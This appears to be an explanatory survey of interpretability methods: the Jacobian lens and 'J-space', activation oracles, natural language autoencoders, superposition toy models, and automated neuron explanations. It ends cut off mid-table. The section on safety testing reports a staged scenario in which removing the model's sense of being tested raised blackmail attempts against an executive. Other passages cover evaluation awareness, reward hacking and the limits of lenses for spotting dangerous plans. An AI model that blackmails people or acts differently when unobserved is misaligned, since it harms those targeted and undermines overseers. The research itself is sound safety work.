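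Averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the logit for "spider" by 2 in each of two passages, but raises the logit for "Tuesday" by 4 in one passage and lowers it by 4 in the other. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "spider", not "Tuesday".

Translating an activation h means multiplying it by J(ℓ) and then applying the normalisation and unembedding as before. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. In the example with two coordinates, J(ℓ) swaps the coordinates, turning (3, 1) into (1, 3), so "spider" correctly comes first.

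The same matrix also gives each token a direction, called its J-lens vector. If u is the token's unembedding vector, the J-lens vector is v = J(ℓ)ᵀu, where ᵀ swaps the matrix's rows and columns. For "spider", u is (0, 1) and v is (1, 0). The dot product of v with the activation (3, 1) is 3, the same score as before. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that v is also the best steering direction to first order. On average, a very small step along v raises the token's score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

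Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the advantage over the tuned lens in his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A map fitted by regression captures whatever tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions the model computes only in later layers. A derivative describes a change too small to trigger that later processing, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now. It also helps to count effects on later positions in the text. For example, at the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next token but likely to appear soon afterwards.

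Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked the intermediate word higher than the other lenses did on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. Averaging over only 10 passages was enough for it to beat the other lenses. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which fits the idea that predicting the output and exposing the steps towards it are different tasks.

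On two-step questions, ablating the vector for the intermediate word from either older lens changed the model's output about half as much as ablating the corresponding J-lens vector. Barez and colleagues' claim that the older lenses are largely useless for interventions therefore seems too strong.

### The J-space and its share of the activation

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with nonnegative coefficients.

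Suppose a plane contains three J-lens vectors and only one may be used at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. An activation's J-space component is the point on these rays nearest to the activation, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. With 25 vectors in thousands of dimensions, the shape is more complicated, but the definition is the same.

The limit of 25 comes from a test in which the researchers added J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25. These vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. They represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since one idea can activate many related words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words,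 only about six of the words it had read were among the top 25 at any given comma, even counting words that appeared at any middle layer.

The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the network and turn into plain next-token predictions in the last few layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the J-space in the layers between with the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness places in the brain, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

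### Reporting a concept and reasoning with it

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was prominent in the J-lens reading. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", without changing anything perpendicular to those two vectors, and the model answered "Rugby".

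The J-lens picks out vectors by their effect on output words, so the success of this experiment is unsurprising. A harder test is to change reasoning that the model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without writing the word. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer matching the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

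The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8". To check, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was probably using the intermediate word before it computed the answer.

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each concept, they built a direction from a difference of means, without using the J-lens. They then split the direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the two-step questions.

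| What the researchers exchanged | Naming a held concept: replacement among the top 5 outputs | Two-step question: matching answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row, which matters most, shows that when the remainder had an effect, it was mainly because later layers used it to write the new concept back into the J-space.

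The exchanges often fail, though. In another test, a single exchange had to change the answers to several questions about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. It produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector.

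### What Claude can do without the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking the answer itself. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, trivia questions and a simple cipher all fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding an answer in a given passage was almost unaffected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

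Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as losing higher-order thinking while keeping fluency and the recall of simple facts. The results only partly fit that description, because performance also fell on trivia questions, which are mostly simple recall. Most of the tasks that held up involve choosing an option or copying from a passage, while most of those that got worse involve producing new words. Since the J-lens selects vectors by their effect on words, some of the damage may be to word production rather than to thought.

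More specific experiments avoid this problem by changing one concept and varying the task. Researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations while it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

The character count from the previous section behaved similarly. While Claude was only continuing text of a fixed width, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how long a line was, the J-lens did show numbers, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases, but uses the J-space only to report it or to do something unusual with it. A well-practised behaviour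 could therefore leave no trace in the J-lens, which limits the lens's use for detecting dangerous plans.

### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, using a lens averaged over 25 passages. They confirmed that J-lens vectors affect what the model reports, though the effect was weak. They had moderate success getting the model to hold a concept in mind on request. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words also worked.

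The tests on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate word had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the result doesn't show that the model reasons through the intermediate word. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris are too closely related in the model. He is convinced that models have some internal working memory for intermediate results, but he considers the J-lens a noisy approximation of it. He thinks it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

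The J-lens also does modestly better in smaller checks on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the logit lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using one prompt about an animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranks first in the J-lens reading at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which Minerva-7B has information that it leaves out of its output. In the middle layers, the logit lens found 21 such prompts, and the J-lens found the same 21 plus four more. In early layers, each lens found a few that the other missed, which looks like noise.

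In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive that the lens should favour directions along which small changes grow and stay consistent as they pass through the network. They say this explains the earlier results, but take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. Some of the J-space's special properties may therefore come from how the lens selects its vectors.

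Anthropic stresses safety testing more than any other application. In a staged scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the vectors for such words were removed, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, and the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda objects that the intervention may mostly stop the model from writing those words, which then changes the rest of its reasoning.

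*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides an outside test of the J-lens, measuring how well readings at the start of a model's reply predict whether the model will emit a particular marker. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's way of scoring the J-lens reading had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, though one set of prompts stayed near chance. The J-lens therefore carried a signal, but how much researchers found depended heavily on which words they looked for.

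### Activation oracles

A list of single tokens describes many thoughts poorly. The J-lens shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how they are related. Two newer methods produce sentences instead.

An activation oracle, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation from the model they are studying into the oracle's residual stream, in place of some of the text it would normally read, and add a question in plain English, such as "What is the model thinking about?" They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, adjusting its weights until it answers correctly.

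The oracle's accuracy is the share of new questions it answers correctly. The most informative tests use a model with a secret that the testers know, such as one trained to give clues about a word without ever writing it. The secret isn't in the text, so the oracle can't get it by recovering the prompt.

Outside such tests, an oracle can answer fluently without using the activation. One check is to ask the same question with an activation from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, the oracle is relying on the question alone. Another check is to compare the oracle with the same model before its special training. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the oracle's AUC was 0.562 on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, against 0.431 for the model before that training. The J-lens with the longer word list, a far simpler method, reached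 0.821 on the same prompts.

Even a correct answer can mislead, because the oracle, like a powerful probe, may compute something from the activation that the original model never computed.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, a method from 2026, has two parts. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, so the method doesn't need questions with known answers.

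A good score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in the text is true. In an invented example, the description "a question in French about a dangerous dose of medicine" yields a reconstruction that captures 70% of the activation's variance. If deleting "in French" lowers this to 55% and deleting "dangerous" leaves it at 70%, the score supports the claim about French but gives no reason to believe the claim about danger. The part that writes the description and the part that reconstructs the activation could also develop a private code, in which a phrase stands for something other than its ordinary meaning. Rewording the description tests for this, because a paraphrase should allow roughly the same reconstruction if the reconstruction depends on the ordinary meaning.

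Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues consider oracles and autoencoders more expressive than the J-lens, but say they need more resources and are more likely to produce claims with no basis in the activations. In their tests, an automated auditing agent did about as well with the J-lens as with natural language autoencoders in some settings, but the J-lens was much less useful for explaining reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and unexpected switches of language. Nanda finds the comparison encouraging, but he isn't confident enough in natural language autoencoders to be sure that the explanations counted as correct really were.

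## Superposition: how a network could hold more features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This explanation is hard to check in a large model because nobody has a list of the model's features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training tiny networks on features they had invented.

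### The toy model

Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m coordinates and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with every direction. Adding b shifts each result by a constant, called the bias, and ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the researchers set.

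In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of decreasing importance and only two dimensions. When no feature values were zero, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When 80% of the values were zero, it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When 90% were zero, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

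The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, such a network can represent at most as many features as it has dimensions. Suppose two features are each either 0 or 1, and the network stores them in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel.

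Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare the expected squared error of storing two features as an opposite pair with that of storing one and always reading the other as 0. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the error is 2p² for the pair and p for the single feature. For p = 0.1, that is 0.02 against 0.1, and the pair has the lower error whenever p is below one half. They also show that a linear readout of h can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that a ReLU would recover almost perfectly.

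### The pentagon

Suppose five directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and directions that aren't neighbours have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. Let the bias be −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. If the features are A to E in order around the pentagon and every active feature has the value 1, the readings are:

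| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, and the other four readings are 0. A's reading is too low, but longer directions would correct it. For example, with directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.445, A would read 1.44 − 0.445 = 0.995 and its neighbours would still read 0. Trained networks lengthen their directions in this way.

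The last row shows the failure. The active features, A and C, each come out as 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into 0, while B, which is absent, comes out as 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309.

This matters less when features are sparse. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only 2% contain more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain more than one, and the pentagon would work poorly.

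The table also suggests which features should be neighbours. A and B don't interfere with each other when both are active, but A and C do. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on data in which some features tended to occur together, it gave those features perpendicular directions if it had room and put them side by side if it didn't. It tended to put features that never occur together opposite each other.

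### Sudden changes between arrangements

A network with two features and one dimension can drop a feature, give it the whole dimension, or store both as an opposite pair. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features and found fairly sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The boundaries are sharp because the loss curves of two arrangements cross as sparsity changes, so the best solution jumps from one to the other. Similarly, when one of five features arranged in a pentagon becomes rarer, the others first move closer to it. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represents the rare feature.

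In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for a model with two features and no bias. He found that some solutions turn into others gradually rather than suddenly, and that when both features are common and important, the network may give them nearly the same direction.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small groups with regular shapes. Each feature's share of a dimension can be measured as its squared length divided by the sum of all features' squared projections onto its direction, including its own. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5, so five features share two dimensions. Features in opposite pairs get 1/2, those in triangles 2/3 and those in tetrahedra 3/4, and the trained networks' features clustered at these fractions. Elhage and colleagues found the geometry almost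 "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was peculiar to their model. Their caution was justified, because a similar model with a quadratic objective, described by Shi and colleagues, tends to form one large block of overlapping features instead of small polygons.

### Why high-dimensional spaces have so much room

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, and a space with m dimensions has room for m. But if the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with m.

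The dot product of two random directions in m dimensions is a sum of m small terms, of which about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. The probability that its absolute value exceeds a limit ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit stays below one as long as N is less than e^(mε²/4). Doubling the number of dimensions squares this bound, so a limit of 0.2 allows about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

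These figures are higher than the number of features a network can use, because the overlaps of all the active features add up. If k features with random directions are active in m dimensions, the interference on any one reading is about √(k/m). In 1,000 dimensions, 10 active features produce interference of about 0.1, which a negative bias can remove. With 500 active features it is about 0.7, nearly as large as the signal. Elhage and colleagues point out that if every feature is active at a fixed rate, adding features also raises the number active at once. The number of features a network can recover then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The ratio of features to dimensions is higher when features are sparser.

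Compressed sensing, an older field of mathematics, studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements. Many lists of feature values can produce the same vector h, but usually only one is sparse. In the pentagon, an h equal to A's direction could come from A with the value 1, or from its two neighbours with the value 1.618 each. An algorithm called basis pursuit selects the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. That sum is 1 for A alone and 3.24 for the two neighbours, so the algorithm correctly selects A.

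For suitable sets of directions, basis pursuit can recover any k active features out of d from roughly k log(d/k) dimensions. Shi and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k². Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for basis pursuit and quadruples those needed for a linear map. A network layer applies a linear map and a ReLU, which is more computation than a linear map alone but much less than an optimisation algorithm like basis pursuit. Basis pursuit also requires the directions in advance, but researchers don't know them in a trained network and use sparse autoencoders to estimate them.

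### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. The absolute value of a number is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so separate circuits would need two neurons per feature, and 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, they shared neurons, and the network represented more than 40 of them, though only approximately.

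In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network by hand for the harder task of computing "A and B" for every pair in a list of features that are either 0 or 1. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read "A and B", one averages all the neurons whose subsets include both.

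Suppose each subset contains a tenth of the features. If only A and B are active, every neuron in the average has the value 2 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1. If only A is active, the average is 0. If only A and C are active, the correct answer is still 0, but about a tenth of the neurons in the average also have C in their subsets, so the average is about 0.1. The errors stay small as long as few features are active. They could still grow over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate these layers with others that reduce the error.

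This proves that such networks exist when the number of features is very large, but not that training would find them. The sizes are also impractical. For a million features, the main term in the bound is about 25 billion neurons, although that is still fewer than the 500 billion pairs. Another of their results is that a suitable random one-layer network, with no training, makes every "A and B" readable with a small error. So finding such a combination in a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

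A network needs many more neurons to compute features than to store them. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Storing them takes only about log m′ dimensions when few are active. Doubling a layer's width could therefore square the number of features it can store, but would at most roughly quadruple the number it can compute. The bound applies to a network design that must handle every task in the class, and a single task may need fewer neurons.

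### A disputed example of learned computation

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network stored its inputs along random directions that overlapped slightly, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried this overlap to the output. They showed that training the network was equivalent to training the neurons alone to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes a little of each feature into the others. The neurons could lower the loss by fitting Mx. When M was set to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they trained a network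 with the mixing and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. They couldn't fully explain what the original network does, but these results are good evidence that its low loss came from the mixing.

A follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), got the intended behaviour by training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, with the bypass removed. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives a total squared error of 1, while an error of 0.75 on both gives 1.125, so squared error favours sacrificing one feature. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.63, which favours sharing the error.

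With the new loss, the network computed all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times higher. So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one layer and with an unusual loss. Language models are trained with neither of these losses, so whether their training favours computation in superposition remains an open question.

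### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. In an MLP, the ReLU makes training somewhat favor features that line up with neurons, but this effect may be too weak to matter when features rarely occur together.

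A neuron may also represent a useful combination of quantities. Since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, a network could multiply two numbers using neurons that respond to their sum and their difference. Someone who tested these neurons with x and y separately would call them polysemantic, although the network has only two quantities to represent.

Compositional codes can represent even more items per neuron. Four neurons that are each on or off can form 16 patterns, enough to label 16 words, with each neuron on for eight unrelated words. Only the whole pattern identifies a word, so the code fails if the network has to represent two words at once, because adding their patterns doesn't represent both. Elhage and colleagues treat codes like this as extreme superposition, which is reasonable if one only counts items per neuron. But for the same reason, a method that splits activations into sums of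 features would probably misread them.

Neurons may become polysemantic by chance alone. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there. For example, if 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons are free. In 2026 Nick Cammarata argued that superposition may not be the cause of polysemantic neurons in language models at all.

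A rotation can give each perpendicular feature its own neuron, but no rotation can do this when there are more features than neurons.

### Evidence from language models

At least some directions in a language model must overlap. Its vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the tokens' unembedding vectors can't all be perpendicular. Word vectors provide older evidence of superposition. In 2018, Arora and colleagues showed that, under a simple model of how text arises, the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of one vector for each meaning. They recovered those vectors with sparse coding.

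Many neurons in language models seem to have a clear meaning when researchers look only at their strongest activations, but respond more weakly to other things. In the toy absolute-value networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, which would produce the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance only suggestive.

One argument connects superposition to scaling laws, the regular way a model's loss falls as the model grows. Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m, where m is the model's width. If interference causes most of the loss that depends on width, that loss should also fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it. Shi and colleagues report an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open-weights language models, where the theory predicts 1. With an exponent of 0.91,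 doubling the width would leave about 53% of that loss.

The agreement is fairly close, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined overlaps only in the output layer, where overlap is unavoidable, so the result is weak evidence about the middle layers. The toy model also gives a different exponent when a few features are much more common than the rest. A stronger test would change the amount of interference while keeping the width fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

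Superposition should also make a network more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to its input, because many small overlaps between features can add up to disproportionate damage. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe two projects that estimated superposition in different ways. Researchers in one interpreted their results to mean that more robust networks have less superposition, while those in the other found that the number of features sometimes rises with robustness.

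The toy model can't show how common superposition is in language models, because much of what is in dispute is built into it. Its features are sparse by design, each has a single direction, and the network is trained only to reproduce them. A language model is trained to predict text, and it may drop features that don't help. To demonstrate superposition in one of its middle layers, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions and show that the model uses them. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than the other causes.

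## How many neurons can be understood directly

If most neurons had one understandable function, researchers could study them directly, and superposition would matter much less in practice. Checking whether they do takes a lot of work, even for a small model. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need nearly 13 years of full-time work to describe them all.

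### Describing and scoring neurons automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this job to GPT-4. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads pieces of text that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation listed beside each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 reads other text together with the explanation, but without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
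3. A program scores the explanation by how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 means the explanation was no help.

Here is an invented example with a single short sentence:

| | The | ferry | left | the | harbour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "boats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
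| Predicted from "boats and the places where they dock" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |

The second explanation scores higher because it also covers "harbour". Predicting 10 where the real activation is 8 barely lowers the score, since correlation depends on the pattern of activations, not their scale.

OpenAI said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, as reported in AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024). Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea for the project, later put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by its most generous measure, or roughly 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons.

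A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no clear meaning, because GPT-4 may have written a poor explanation or predicted badly from a good one. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. They also rose when more capable models wrote the explanations, and when OpenAI trained the network under study with a different activation function. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those people wrote.

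Explanations with high scores can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies two stricter tests to the same GPT-2 XL explanations. The first checks whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The second intervenes on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to represent the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the interventions had little or no effect.

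Since then the method has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Newer systems generate many descriptions of each neuron and keep the one that a scorer trained for this task rates highest.

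### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that questions the reason for looking beyond neurons. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that first persuaded researchers that it occurs, including the neurons he had helped to publish.

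His best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, the cat-and-car neuron, which he and his co-authors had presented in *Zoom In* as having unrelated meanings. According to *What are polysemantic neurons*, if the neuron represented a single concept such as "sleekness", it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but researchers had found that neurons like this one responded only to cats and cars.

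Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the neuron most and concluded that they share a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet train activate it too, while round shapes inhibit it.

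The pool table and the train are better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody would have predicted them from the 2020 description. But that description also included cat legs, which fit a V shape less obviously. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This claim is weaker than calling the neuron a pure V-shape detector, because it doesn't require the neuron to respond as strongly to a V in a road map as to a cat's face.

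Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread across several dog neurons in the next. He and Chris Olah, the lead author, had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they had supposed.

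### Retraining InceptionV1

In the original InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and says that weak tools made those layers look even worse than they were. To test this, he retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He kept the model size and the training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

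This is probably his strongest evidence. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts to share them, a network of the same size trained on the same data should have had about the same shortage. He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. In the small ones, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in the large ones different neurons respond to specific kinds. Under superposition, the small networks should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts, although a network short of space can also leave features out, as the toy model did when its features weren't sparse.

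This evidence still covers only one family of image classifiers, and much depends on what counts as easy to interpret. Older evidence also points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes using sparse autoencoders to split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into simpler features and to find curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. The splitting alone isn't conclusive, because an autoencoder might also split a coherent car neuron into features for different kinds of car. The extra curve detectors are harder to explain if every feature has its own neuron.

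### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think the neuron was polysemantic.

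The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, but he hadn't yet watched neurons develop over training. He has now also retrained the original version of InceptionV1, and its late layers are still messy. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw that they had spread into neighbouring concepts.

Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs turn out to respond to one thing once those inputs are decoded or translated. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a case from a frontier language model. One neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and translating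 the Bengali also led back to "pr".

He claims that superposition is rare enough to ignore when studying a network, though he doesn't claim that it never happens. He lists it among five possible causes of a neuron that looks polysemantic. The others are recursive generalization, poor tools, poor explanations and a network that learned badly.

### From 1.7% to 90%

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weights language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely connected things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

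A neuron pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activation range. A neuron with a ReLU has only a positive end. Neurons in Qwen3 multiply two numbers together, so they can also have large negative activations, which push the residual stream in the opposite direction. If a neuron responded to boats at its positive end and to contract law at its negative end, each pole would have one job, but the neuron would have two. With 10% of poles lacking a single job, the share of neurons with a single job at each end is between 80% and 90%, and reaches 90% only if those poles always come in pairs.

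| Result | Model and sample | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Interpretable by the automated project's most generous measure |
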